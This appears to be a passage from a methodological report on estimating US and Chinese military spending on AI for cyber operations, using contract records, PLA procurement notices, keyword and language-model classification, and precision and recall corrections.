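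OpenAI's two agreements also show how ceilings can distort a ranking. The deal with the AI office has an announced value 57 times that of the Cyber Command deal, but the Cyber Command deal has 75% more money committed to it.

### Cyber Command's contract with Twenty

Cyber Command's contract with Twenty, a startup in Arlington, Virginia, is one of the clearest public examples of a contract for AI in offensive cyber operations. The company, also known as XX, wants to use AI to help military hackers automate and speed up break-ins to computer networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025). Its chief executive told Axios that the founders set out to "industrialize cyber warfare" (*Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion*, 2026).

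The reports differ on the amount. Bloomberg Government wrote that in the summer of 2025 Twenty signed contracts worth up to $12.6 million. *The Pentagon is spending millions of dollars on AI Hackers* (Griffin, 2026) cited federal contracting records for a single Cyber Command contract worth up to $12.6 million and a separate $240,000 research contract with the Navy. Red Hot Cyber, a trade outlet, gave the same two figures. The maximum total is therefore either $12.6 million or about $12.8 million, a difference too small to matter here.

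It matters much more that $12.6 million is a ceiling value, because none of these reports gives the amount Cyber Command had committed. If the obligated share of the ceiling were the same as for Dragos, the obligation would be about $0.3 million. It would be $3.7 million at Nightwing's share and the full $12.6 million at the share for OpenAI's training agreement. Until the analyst finds the obligation in SAM.gov, the estimate should list the contract as "up to $12.6 million" and add nothing for it to the total committed.

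Even without that figure, the contract's date is good evidence that Cyber Command was already buying AI for offensive work through budget lines without an AI label. The command signed the contract before fiscal year 2026, its first year with dedicated AI funding, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The money must therefore have come from somewhere other than the $5 million AI project in the 2026 request.

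Twenty's other government business is harder to trace. The company says it has contracts with both the military and the intelligence agencies but would not give details, according to The Next Web's *A startup that builds offensive cyber weapons just became a $1bn unicorn*. Its intelligence contracts may well be classified and therefore missing from the database. Investors valued Twenty at $1 billion in June 2026, about 79 times the ceiling of the Cyber Command contract, but that valuation reflects what they expect the company to earn and cannot be used to estimate what the government has spent.

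### Why contracts do not add to the budget

Agencies spend part of their budgets through contracts, so adding contract values to budget figures counts the same money twice. If an agency signs $60 million of contracts from a $100 million budget line, the total is still $100 million, not $160 million. The contracts show where $60 million went, and the other $40 million may be pay, travel or money not yet committed.

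The problem is harder to spot when the records do not show which budget line funded an agreement. OpenAI's agreement with Cyber Command began on October 16, 2025, before Congress had provided any annual money for 2026. The payment must therefore have come from an earlier year's appropriation or from the reconciliation act, even though the agreement seems to fit the command's AI project for 2026. If it came from the act's $250 million for AI at Cyber Command, adding it to that sum would count it twice. If it came from an older operation and maintenance account, it may be AI spending that no named budget line includes.

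An analyst can add a contract to the minimum estimate only after identifying the account that paid for it and checking that the estimate does not already include that money. If the upper limit comes from a budget total, the contract should never raise it, because the total already includes everything the agency buys from that budget.

### How ceiling values inflated a growth figure

The best-known attempt to measure federal AI spending from these records is a series of studies for Brookings, a Washington think tank. In *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024) searched contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI." They found that the potential value of the contracts had risen almost 1,200%, from $355 million to $4.561 billion, while obligations had risen about 159%, from $261 million to $675 million.

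Nearly all of the difference came from two groups of contracts. Agencies had signed 226 contracts with a ceiling of $15 million each and 25 with a ceiling of $30 million each, but had not yet committed any money to them. Those ceilings add up to $4.14 billion, or 91% of the total. Without them, potential value would have risen to only $421 million, an increase of 19%. Larson and colleagues suggested that officials had set the ceilings at the highest amount they were authorized to sign for so that they could add money later.

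The remaining $421 million is less than the $675 million obligated, which should be impossible if both figures cover the same contracts. The obligations probably include older contracts that the ceiling total leaves out. If so, the growth in obligations is also uncertain, but it is still a better guide to spending than the 1,200% figure.

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), an update from May 2026, found much larger sums. The table shows the three sets of contracts, with amounts in millions of dollars and dates as they appear in the update.

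| Contracts from | Obligated | Potential value | Share obligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 261 | 355 | 74% |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | 675 | 4,561 | 15% |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 7,200 | 91,800 | 8% |

The share of potential contract value that agencies had obligated fell from 74% to 8%, so ceiling values have become a much worse measure of spending. Dawson, Denford and Desouza report in *Federal AI Spending in 2026* that most of the potential value is in contracts that agencies price order by order or by the supplier's costs. Palantir's agreement with the Army has a ceiling equal to 11% of the 2026 total, though the keyword search may not have included the agreement in that total.

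The periods also differ in length. The update reports that obligations rose by 966%, but the last period is about 30 months long and the one before it about 20. Per month, obligations rose roughly sevenfold (about 610%). The 2024 study described its new contracts as covering only one year, which would make the monthly increase a little over fourfold. AI contracting grew very quickly by any of these measures, but the exact rate depends on the dates used, and the two studies give different ones.

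Fortune (2024) avoided the ceiling problem by counting money paid, and reported about $700 million over two years for AI contracts at the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. The largest Pentagon contract, with the technology firm ECS, had paid out $117 million of a planned $174 million. The planned amount had grown since the original award, so an analyst should record the date when any ceiling value was correct.

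None of these totals separates cyber from other uses of AI, and all of them depend on officials mentioning AI in the record. Toh and Ayoub started from suppliers instead, and found that Palantir and Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons, each earned a little over $900 million from defense contracts in fiscal year 2025. Their method includes contracts whose descriptions never mention AI, but it also counts everything else those companies sell. For cyber operations, this method works best with small, specialized firms such as Twenty, because nearly all of their military sales are likely to be relevant.

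## Collecting tenders and award notices from the Chinese military

China publishes no budget line for AI or for cyber operations, so an analyst can't start from one and look for the contracts beneath it, as with US spending. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives China's official defense budget for 2021 as $209 billion. It reports that the last year for which China published a breakdown was 2017, when equipment took 41% of the money. Without itemized lines, an analyst also can't subtract known spending from the total, as in the US estimates, and the ceiling for AI would be the entire equipment budget.

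Analysts of China therefore start with the tenders and award notices that the PLA publishes.

### The PLA's procurement websites

The PLA opened its website for weapons and equipment, weain.mil.cn, on January 4, 2015. The site lists the military's equipment needs, procurement notices, policies and suppliers, according to International Business Times UK's *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent*. The article also says officials planned to release procurement information on the first working day of every January and July. A jump in notices in either month may therefore reflect the release schedule, so comparing the same months in different years is safer.

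DefenseMirror's *China Unveils Military Weapon Procurement Website* (2015) reported that officials wanted to break down barriers in procurement and tie the military more closely to civilian industry. This probably explains why the notices can be so detailed, because a company that has never worked for the PLA needs more explanation than a state-owned arms maker that has supplied it for decades.

The PLA moved its purchases onto the site in stages. In April 2015 it held its first open competition there, for items worth about 90 million yuan ($14.5 million) (People's Daily Online, *PLA weaponry procurement costs 'significantly' less*, 2015). It first posted research projects in August 2016, when it released more than 800 with 3.7 billion yuan ($557 million) of funding (People's Daily Online, *China releases weaponry research project information*, 2016). A rise in notices during these years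 is poor evidence of a rise in spending, because the PLA was publishing kinds of purchases it had not published before.

The PLA also has a general procurement site, the military procurement network, for ordinary goods, services and building work. A cyber unit might advertise a research project on one site and buy the servers for it through the other, so an analyst needs to collect from both.

### From statement of intent to award

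A cyber unit that wants software to sort intrusion alerts may first post a requirement, stating what it intends to acquire. It may also post an inquiry to ask suppliers for information such as prices, and a bid solicitation to invite formal offers. It posts a modification if the terms change, or an annulment if the purchase does not go ahead. Finally, it posts an award notice for either the winner of a competition or a single supplier chosen without one.

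CSET collected 66,207 notices from April to November 2020 for its 2021 study. The table gives the number of each type and the share that the PLA and state-owned arms makers marked as confidential or secret. It leaves out 13,034 notices that CSET grouped as "other".

| Type of notice | What an analyst can learn | Notices | Confidential or secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A capability the buyer lacks | 5,620 | 52% |
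| Inquiry | What the buyer is pricing | 12,931 | 5% |
| Bid solicitation | Technical details, deadline, sometimes a budget | 10,691 | 30% |
| Modification or annulment | Changed terms or a failed purchase | 2,845 | 25% |
| Award after bidding | Winner, often the price and some losing bidders | 17,239 | 13% |
| Award to a single supplier | Winner, sometimes the price | 3,847 | 8% |

Buyers restrict requirements far more often than awards, which makes sense because a requirement reveals a weakness that the military has not yet fixed, while an award may reveal little more than a company and a vague title. A collection of public notices is therefore least complete for the stage that would show the most about the PLA's plans. The low figure for single-supplier awards probably arises because a unit that has already chosen its supplier has little reason to post a secret purchase at all, not because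 such purchases are less sensitive.

A tender proves that a unit wanted something, although the unit may never have bought it. An award notice shows that a supplier won the work but often gives less technical detail. An analyst has to link the notices by project number or title before adding up any amounts, because adding a tender's budget to the price in the later award would count one purchase twice.

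The PLA's five service branches made only 3,726, or 20%, of the 18,354 public awards in the 2020 collection. State-owned arms makers made most of the others, and regional commands and military research institutes made smaller numbers. Adding company awards to military ones is another way to count the same money twice. If the Air Force pays a state-owned company $10 million for drones and the company pays $2 million of that to a camera supplier, the two notices add up to $12 million, but the military has spent $10 million.

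### Where the secret purchases go

A public tender has to describe the product well enough for strangers to bid on it, which would expose a secret hacking tool. The PLA can instead invite companies it has already cleared, or go straight to one supplier. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) notes that a company that does well on a public contract can gain access to nonpublic and invitation-only ones. Small public awards may therefore lead to larger contracts that outsiders never see.

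Secret purchases can still appear on the public site. In 2017 the South China Morning Post reported that weain.mil.cn had information on more than 2,000 projects, and that 531 of the requirements involved classified information. The restricted notices in CSET's 2020 collection have titles, but only the public ones include details such as the buyer and the announcement text. An analyst can count the restricted notices and sometimes guess their subjects from the titles, but cannot tell what the purchases cost.

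### What the awards from 2023 and 2024 add up to

The largest public study of the PLA's AI purchases covers 2,857 award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. McFaul and colleagues included anything that supports AI or autonomous systems, from language models to drones. They found prices in 2,090 of the notices, totaling $535.5 million.

The awards with prices therefore averaged about $256,000. If the 767 notices without prices had the same average, they would add $197 million and bring the total to about $732 million, or $366 million a year.

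But among suppliers that won at least two awards, prices were missing most often where contracts tended to be small. McFaul and colleagues sorted these suppliers into three groups. Prices were missing for 36% of awards to research institutions, 21% of awards to state-owned enterprises and 22% of awards to other companies. Research institutions also had the smallest average award, about $161,000, compared with $747,000 for state-owned enterprises. The next table includes an estimate that gives each unpriced award the average for its type of supplier, with single-award winners as a fourth group.

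| Assumption about the 767 unpriced awards | Two-year total |
|---|---|
| Worth nothing (priced awards only) | $536 million |
| Half the average priced award | $634 million |
| The average for their type of supplier | $712 million |
| The average priced award | $732 million |
| Twice the average priced award | $929 million |

Adjusting for the type of supplier lowers the total by only $20 million. The reason prices are missing could matter much more. If officials leave them out mainly for sensitive or expensive projects, the true total could be well above $732 million. It could be lower if officials don't bother to include prices for minor studies. An analyst could test this by finding the original bid solicitations for some of the unpriced awards, since a few probably give a budget.

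Averages are also unreliable when a few contracts are very large. The biggest purchase in a separate study of the PLA's computer chips, discussed below, was worth about $55 million, as much as 215 average awards. One contract of that size among the 767 unpriced notices would add more than a quarter to the $197 million estimated for all of them.

These totals include AI of every kind and leave out classified contracts and any work the PLA does with its own staff, so none of them is an estimate of what China spends on AI for cyber operations.

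### Correcting the growth rate

McFaul and colleagues report that the number of notices rose by 16%, from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The increase is actually 20.2%. They may have divided by the later number, which gives 16.8%. They also call May to December a seven-month period, although it is eight months. Their figure for the increase in value is correct, as the total rose from $162.8 million to $183.2 million, or 12.5%.

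The comparison starts in May because a set of contracts from January to April 2023 is missing from the data, so comparing all of 2023 with all of 2024 would have made growth look faster than it was. But subtracting the two eight-month totals from the full dataset leaves 569 notices worth $189.5 million, or 35% of the total value of notices with a listed price. Spending in those omitted months may have changed quite differently.

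### How CSET reached $1.6 billion in 2021

The widely quoted estimate that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI comes from CSET's earlier study. The estimate is based on contracts from 2020, before the current generation of AI models, so it is now mainly useful as history and as an example of how to estimate such spending.

CSET found that 343 of 18,354 public contract awards, or 1.9%, were AI-related. It then assumed that equipment had the same share of the official budget in 2021 as in 2017, which gives $86 billion in equipment spending. Applying the 1.9% to that amount gives an estimate of $1.6 billion for AI.

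The contracts themselves were worth far less. Only 205 of the 343 had prices, and those added up to $49 million. (One of the study's notes gives this as 3.5 billion yuan, but $49 million is about 0.35 billion yuan.) If the unpriced contracts had the same average value, the total would be $82 million for eight months, or about $123 million a year. The published estimate is 13 times that because it assumes that AI makes up the same share of hidden equipment spending as of public notices.

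That assumption is weak because the 1.9% is a share of notices, not of money. Each public award notice counts once, whether it is for ball bearings, toilet seats or combat drones. If the average AI contract were worth half as much as the average equipment contract, AI's share of the money would be 0.95% and the estimate would fall to about $0.8 billion. The estimate also depends on which buyers are counted. Among the five service branches, 5% of equipment contracts were for AI, and applying that share to the same $86 billion gives $4.3 billion.

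CSET called its figure a floor, reasoning that public contracts would probably omit research money and the most expensive AI projects. That is a reasonable argument that the true amount is higher. But if a floor counts only identified money, as in the US estimates, the floor for those eight months of 2020 was $49 million.

The two studies don't show how much the PLA's AI purchases changed between 2020 and 2024. CSET found 343 contracts in eight months of 2020 and 1,249 notices in eight months of 2024, but it used a much longer list of keywords and a language model for the second study. It would have found more contracts even if the PLA had bought exactly the same things.

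### Notices that disappear

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. CSET quotes from the requests without identifying individual documents because they are sensitive and no longer online. Readers therefore can't look up a project, check the translation or find out whether the PLA made an award. CSET did release the raw contract data for its 2021 study.

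CSET's data for the same two years contain more than three requests for every award notice. Some projects must have failed or gone through several rounds of bidding, but others probably led to awards that the PLA never published or that CSET did not capture, so the ratio cannot be used as a success rate.

Deleted notices can also create a false trend. If a unit posts 100 notices every year and 30% of those still online disappear each year, a collector will find 70 notices from one year ago, 49 from two years ago and 34 from three years ago. The unit's purchases will seem to be growing by 43% a year, although they haven't changed.

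Foreign visitors may have trouble reaching the sites. When a reporter for Military.com, a US news site, tried weain.mil.cn just after its launch, the link failed but a cached copy loaded, according to *China Launches Weapons Acquisition Website* (2015). Deliberate blocking or an overloaded new server could have caused this. An analyst can tell which by requesting the same page from several countries at about the same time and repeating the test over several days. If the page consistently loads in China and fails elsewhere, blocking is the likely explanation. The log should record a failed connection as a failure, because a blank entry could later be mistaken for a day without purchases.

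Fear of leaks gives officials a reason to publish less. In 2023 the PLA disqualified China Far East International Tendering, a company that ran tenders for it, over what the military called "serious risks" of leaking secrets. The South China Morning Post's *China’s military disqualifies procurement company for ‘serious risks’ of leaked secrets* reports that the company had been buying for the Strategic Support Force, which was then responsible for cyber operations, and that the problems involved email, the messaging app WeChat and unprotected computers. In 2017 the company was one of the ten leading agents for classified military projects.

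A tendering agent that has seen a competitor lose its business this way will probably use vaguer titles and post fewer attachments. If that happens, analysts will be able to identify fewer notices as cyber work, even if spending stays the same. Many titles are already vague. The awards that McFaul and colleagues describe include a control system for "a certain type of UAV" and the design of "a certain model algorithm".

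### Resellers, shell companies and mixed orders

Some public notices give a misleading picture of the purchase. The best evidence concerns Nvidia's AI chips, which US export controls are supposed to keep from the Chinese military. For *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the corporate-records firm WireScreen examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and found over 540 that named a specific chip model. The A100, which the United States barred from sale to China in October 2022, appeared in 177 of them.

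The study traced 374 companies behind these transactions. Some were large, publicly listed distributors. Others were shell companies with a single employee, set up only to bid for one buyer, and some had switched from trading food to distributing chips on the same day they changed their names. A search for well-known AI companies will miss such suppliers, so here too it is best to start with the buyer. Suppliers that change their names can be tracked by their registration numbers, which stay the same.

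Buyers' names change too. The Cyberspace Force was created in April 2024, but WireScreen assigns earlier purchases to its units. A search for "Cyberspace Force" alone would miss the notices those units issued as part of the Strategic Support Force. The five-digit numbers the PLA uses to identify units can help link notices from before and after the change.

Product names are also unreliable. Military units often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the notices seemed to be for domestic equipment. The PLA's logistics force also signed a 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) agreement for computing hours in a commercial data center. The military never took possession of any chips, so a search for hardware purchases would miss the agreement.

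Some AI equipment is part of a larger order. The Wire China describes a construction contract worth 2.56 million yuan ($354,000) that a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded in late 2022. Its deliverables included four Nvidia workstations. Counting the whole contract as AI spending would include the cost of the building work, while searching only equipment purchases would miss the workstations. Chinese universities place similar mixed orders. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a US research group that investigates security threats, found that restricted Nvidia chips were often part of large orders for many products, handled by regional resellers.

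An award does not prove delivery. WireScreen concluded that the PLA had been acquiring the chips for years, but it found failed tenders and shortages among suppliers. The Wire China points out that the records do not show whether the restricted products reached the military. One supplier, Sitonholy, won a 780,000 yuan (about $117,000) contract in 2022 to provide data-processing accelerators to a cyber unit in Guangdong, but no public evidence shows whether it fulfilled the order. Nvidia dismissed the idea that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" and said China has plenty of its own chips. An award is good evidence that a unit wanted a product and chose a supplier, but the amount belongs under planned purchases until another source confirms delivery.

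The chip records include some of the clearest links to cyber operations. In January 2024 a cyber unit sought servers with A100-class chips and required that they run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. Hashcat uses the chips to try huge numbers of passwords and does not need machine learning, so not every AI chip should be counted as AI spending. Another unit bought Nvidia chips in 2023 along with security equipment from Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and other US companies, which WireScreen considered consistent with a range for practicing attacks.

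### Suppliers that the PLA has banned

The PLA also publishes penalties against companies that break its bidding rules, and these notices can fill some of the gaps. Researchers at Natto Thoughts, which studies cyber threats, compared the penalties with company disclosures and Chinese press reports. They found at least 21 enforcement actions against cybersecurity companies between 2021 and 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans*. The PLA has suspended or permanently barred more than a dozen leading companies since 2024.

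The Natto team attributed six of the 21 cases to the Cyberspace Force. A penalty for misconduct in bidding to that force is evidence that the force was buying in the company's field, even if the original tender has vanished, because the company must have taken part in a competition to break its rules. But a penalty notice may not identify the product, and most cybersecurity companies sell firewalls and other conventional products, so an analyst shouldn't add anything to an AI total because of such a notice.

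The system has three levels: a private warning list, a suspension list and a public blacklist for serious offenses. Outsiders cannot see the warnings, so the public count is a minimum. Penalties can also grow over time. TopSec, one of China's leading firewall makers, received a three-year suspension in 2024 after the PLA accused it of colluding with other bidders on an Army contract. The PLA later extended the suspension to every branch, and in January 2026 it banned the company for life.

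An analyst who tracks a few large suppliers needs these suspension dates. If TopSec's awards stop in 2024, the likely reason is its suspension, and the PLA may be buying the same products from another supplier. Companies that collude on bids can also charge more than the work is worth, so a rise in the value of awards while they are colluding could partly reflect inflated prices.

SecurityWeek adds that the penalties were for bidding misconduct, not faulty products, and that the Natto researchers believe the PLA still depends heavily on these companies. The bans are therefore weak evidence that China's cyber capabilities are declining. They are better evidence that the PLA is supervising its purchases more closely, which might eventually make published prices more reliable.

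### Saving the notices before they vanish

An analyst should save a notice the day they find it, because it may be gone within months. The saved copy should include the full page in Chinese, a screenshot, every attachment, the URL, and the date and time of collection. Attachments are especially important because they may contain the technical specifications when the page itself has only a title and a deadline.

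A second copy with an independent archive lets other people check that the analyst did not alter the page. McFaul and colleagues archived many of the suppliers' websites they cite with Perma.cc, a service that stores permanent copies of web pages. But publishing copies of sensitive military notices might encourage officials to remove more of them. The analyst can instead keep each file private and publish its hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. If the analyst releases the file later, readers can use the hash to confirm that it is the same one.

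The analyst should run the same searches on the same sites at fixed intervals, and return to each saved page to record whether it is unchanged, edited or gone. These return visits produce a removal rate, which lets the analyst recognize the kind of false growth described above. They also catch later annulments, so that canceled purchases can be taken out of the total.

Private collections can help with earlier years. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) draws on the company's archive of more than 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020, many times the size of CSET's 2020 collection. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2023) built its own set of PLA records to study how the Chinese military gathers open-source intelligence. Outsiders can't easily check what such archives missed, so an analyst who uses one should ask for monthly record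 counts for each source website. If a month has almost no notices, it's more likely that the collection failed than that the PLA stopped buying.

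## Deciding which records concern AI, cyber and offense

Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes a Chinese procurement platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, which is more than anyone can read. In six months, Jamestown's researchers found dozens of notices for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. At that rate the platform posts about 4.5 million notices in six months, so if "dozens" means 60, about one notice in 75,000 is relevant. An analyst has to let software do most of the sorting and then check how often it is wrong.

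Of the three decisions that each record needs, on AI, cyber and offense, only the first has a published procedure that others can copy.

### How CSET finds the AI notices

McFaul and colleagues developed the following procedure to select their 2,857 award notices, and Probasco and colleagues later used it on tenders.

1. Software searches the notices for any of more than 300 Chinese terms, such as "machine learning", "robot" and "swarm".
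2. It then checks the title of each notice it has found against two more lists. Words on one list mark the notice as AI, and words on the other mark it as something else.
3. Separately, gpt-4.1-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, judges the notice against a written definition of AI.
4. If the title check and the model agree, the researchers accept the result.
5. If they disagree, a person reads the notice and decides.

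People therefore read only the disputed notices, which makes the method practical. The initial search matters most because no later step can recover a notice it misses. It also excludes some false matches. The word "data" in a title counts as a sign of AI, but a notice about a data cable would not pass the initial search unless it also contained a more specific term.

### General words and a wide definition

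The lists of title words are crude. "Server", "software", "analysis", "computing" and "experiment" all count as AI. "Equipment", "communication", "construction" and "maintenance" count as something else, although any of them could appear in the title of an AI project.

Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a search can also find one word inside another. The Chinese word for "laboratory" combines "experiment", which is on the AI list, with "room", which is on the other list. The methods appendix gives no rule for a title that matches both lists or neither.

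The non-AI list includes the Chinese word for "target range", which is also part of the usual Chinese term for a cyber range, a closed network on which people practice attack and defense. The title check will therefore reject a notice for a cyber range even if a language model runs the attacks on the range. A person will see the notice only if gpt-4.1-mini gives a different result.

However, the definition is broad. It covers any notice that "may involve" AI systems, hardware that "may incorporate or enable" them, and the collection, processing or labeling of data. It excludes only medical systems.

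An order for ordinary office servers can enter the dataset as AI. Its specification may mention the Intelligent Platform Management Interface, a common standard for controlling servers remotely that has nothing to do with AI. That name is on the initial search list, so the notice passes the first step. The word "server" in the title then counts as AI, and gpt-4.1-mini could reasonably answer yes when asked whether the hardware may enable AI. If it does, the two methods agree, so nobody reads the notice before the order is added.

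Agreement between two methods is good evidence only if they make different mistakes. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 notices unrelated to AI get through the initial search, and the title check wrongly accepts 20% of them and the model 10%. If the mistakes are unrelated, both methods will wrongly accept 2% of the notices, or 200. If the model is wrong only where the title check is also wrong, the number is 1,000. Since a word like "server" can mislead both, the overlap is probably between the two.

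Replacing gpt-4.1-mini with a much stronger current model would reduce some mistakes, but a better model will still count every notice that a wide definition covers. Having people read a random sample of the notices on which the methods agreed would help more. At least two people should read each notice, because how often they disagree shows how clear the definition is.

### Precision, recall and the corrected count

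Two error rates are enough to correct a count. Precision is the share of flagged records that truly belong, and recall is the share of the records that belong that were flagged. Multiplying the flagged count by precision removes the false matches. Dividing by recall then adds back the records that the search missed:

true count = flagged count × precision ÷ recall

In an invented example, a search flags 1,000 notices and rejects 100,000. The analyst reads 200 of the flagged notices and finds 160 that belong, so precision is 80% and about 800 of the 1,000 are correct. The analyst then reads 1,000 of the rejected notices and finds 4 that belong, which suggests that the search missed about 400. Recall is 800 out of 1,200, or 67%, and the corrected count is 1,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.67, or about 1,200.

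The estimate of missed notices is weak because it rests on only 4 hits. Allowing for chance, the number missed could be anywhere from about 110 to 1,020 (a 95% interval), which puts the true count between roughly 900 and 1,800. Reading more rejected notices at random would narrow this range slowly. It is more efficient to read a larger share of the rejected notices where misses are likely, such as those from known cyber units, and a smaller share of the rest, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

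A flagged count can also be right by accident. If precision and recall are both 60%, the formula returns the flagged count unchanged, although 40% of the flagged records are wrong. The total is then usable, but the flagged records can't serve as a list of suppliers or products.

The formula corrects the number of records, not their value. If the 200 false matches in the example are mostly large server orders, removing them would cut the number of records by a fifth but could cut the total value by half. To correct a sum, the analyst has to calculate both rates in yuan or dollars. Recall covers only the notices in the archive, and better sorting cannot fill the gap in coverage left by purchases that the PLA never advertised.

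McFaul and colleagues checked a subset of notices by hand and describe the language model's work as accurate, but they don't publish its precision or recall. Outsiders therefore can't correct the count of 2,857 for the model's errors. The true number would be about 3,670 if precision were 90% and recall 70%, but about 2,220 if precision were 70% and recall 90%.

### Nine thousand tenders or sixteen hundred

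The choice of definition can matter more than any of these errors. Probasco and colleagues found more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from 2023 and 2024, or about 4,500 a year. Datenna found 1,617 AI-related notices in an archive of more than 850,000 records since 2020, or about 320 a year over roughly five years. The first rate is about 14 times the second.

Datenna searched the titles of notices for two words, *zhineng* (智能) and *zhihui* (智慧). It translates them as "smart" and "intelligence", while the CSET lists tend to swap the two translations, so an analyst should search for the Chinese characters rather than a translation. *Zhineng* is also part of the Chinese for "artificial intelligence", so the search catches titles that name AI outright, but it misses those that name only a technique or a component.

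The smaller set differs from the larger one in more than strictness. The next table shows the results of applying the two-word search and CSET's title check to some invented titles.

| Invented title | Two-word search | CSET's title check |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent decision-making software | Flagged | AI |
| Deep learning software | Missed | AI |
| Server purchase | Missed | AI |
| Smart classroom | Flagged | Not AI |
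| Cyber range | Missed | Not AI |

Datenna's notices include a good deal of building security. One example is "Wisdom Rock", a project to protect People's Armed Police facilities by combining information from different levels, including analysis of staff behavior. Most people would count the behavior analysis as AI, but the same heading also covers "smart" facilities and perimeter defenses, where "smart" may mean only that there is an electronic lock.

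The 1,617 notices are 0.19% of Datenna's records, while CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* classified 1.9% of the PLA's public contracts as AI-related. The definitions do not explain the whole gap, because the archives and the kinds of notice in them also differ. Even so, a figure for "the number of Chinese military AI purchases" quoted without its definition could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

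### What the AI tenders contain on cyber

Separating cyber from other AI work is partly a language problem. The Chinese word for "network", *wangluo*, appears in the terms for both "cybersecurity" and "neural network", so searching AI notices for it will also flag a neural network that recognizes ships. Terms such as "intrusion", "vulnerability", "penetration" and "network attack" give fewer false matches, but they miss projects with vague titles.

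Probasco and colleagues instead had people read a large subset of their tenders. The study gives no count by military task because some tenders were too vague to assign to one and others covered several. It therefore shows what kinds of cyber tools PLA units asked for, but not how many or at what cost.

Much of what the units wanted was routine, such as systems to detect and block intrusions, display network traffic so that operators could spot anomalies, and find backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. They also wanted to monitor their users. One tender was for software that would score people by how many dangerous websites they had registered on and how dangerous those sites were. The sites included gambling and loan sites that could expose people to blackmail. It was unclear whether the people being scored were soldiers.

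A tender for "active cyber defense" was more aggressive. The unit wanted to hunt for intruders, lure them into decoy systems (honeypots), trace them to their origin and generate response plans. Tracing an attacker can mean reading logs on one's own machines or breaking into someone else's, and it is unclear from the published quotations which the unit meant.

Another tender was for AI to stress-test encryption methods. This could be defensive, since a defender needs to know which methods are weak. But the unit named MISTY, probably a reference to MISTY1, a standard that the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. The researchers suggest that the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages as well as current ones. This seems plausible because there is little defensive reason to test a foreign standard that its main user has dropped. But MISTY1 is also a well-known textbook cipher, so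 a laboratory might include it as a benchmark.

Most of the tenders for running and securing networks did not mention AI techniques. Probasco and colleagues could not be sure that the PLA was using AI in every cyber case, and they included doubtful cases if the unit wanted to collect large amounts of data for attack or defense. This rule makes sense for a survey of what the PLA might be building, where missing a project is worse than including an ordinary one, but it is a poor one for estimating spending because conventional security software also collects a lot of data.

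A spending analyst can count doubtful cases separately. Suppose there are 100 cyber tenders, of which 20 name an AI technique, 50 ask only for the analysis of large datasets, and 30 do neither. The analyst would then report between 20 and 70 AI tenders. A survey that included every doubtful case would report 70, and readers could not tell that only 20 of them named an AI technique.

The same study lists offensive cyber operations among the capabilities the PLA intends to adopt, but the tenders described in its cyber section are defensive or could serve either offense or defense. The clearest published evidence of offense comes from a notice that CSET's researchers described later.

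### The Anhui training range

In March 2025, a military unit in Anhui Province, eastern China, published a notice for a "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System". According to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, the system is a cyber range that must work with DeepSeek "and other large models". Its required functions include "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

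This notice passes the AI test even under a narrow definition, because the unit named a model. It is also plainly about cyber operations. The title doesn't mention AI or attack, and the word "cybersecurity" suggests defense, so a reader would need the full text to classify the notice correctly.

It is less clear whether the notice concerns offense. A range needs an attacker, and a language model can play that role so that defenders can practice. The same functions could train the PLA's own intruders, or let the unit test an automated attack before using it on a real target. The phrase "capability generation" fits all three uses. McFaul and Bresnick caution that open sources offer only limited visibility into China's offensive cyber capabilities, and they conclude that the PLA is exploring Chinese models to enhance its cyber operations. The notice supports no stronger conclusion, and the article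 gives no price that an analyst could add to a total.

A congressional investigation found a very similar record. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a notice dated July 10 for a military cyber range, which also mentions DeepSeek and uses the same two phrases. The article does not give the year or the province. The notice could be a new attempt to buy the Anhui system, a later phase of that project, or a purchase by a second unit that copied the specification. Until the question can be resolved from the project numbers, an analyst should count one range and note the possible second. The committees that ran the investigation did not identify any live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

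Attack wording alone is weak evidence of an offensive purpose. In November 2026, Southeast University in China issued a tender for automated tools that simulate multi-stage attacks on 5G and wireless links. ChinaTechNews covered the tender under the headline *China's Top Cyber Academy Solicits Automated 5G and Wireless Attack Systems* (2026), but the tools' stated purpose is to evaluate defenses. A search for "attack" would flag this notice as offensive and attribute a university's purchase to the PLA. The word "automated" also doesn't necessarily mean that the tools use AI.

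However, the stated purpose of a tool does not limit what a buyer can do with it. Public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in the fall of 2026. The attacker reportedly used an open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model and was made for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The tool's developers may have intended it only for testing.

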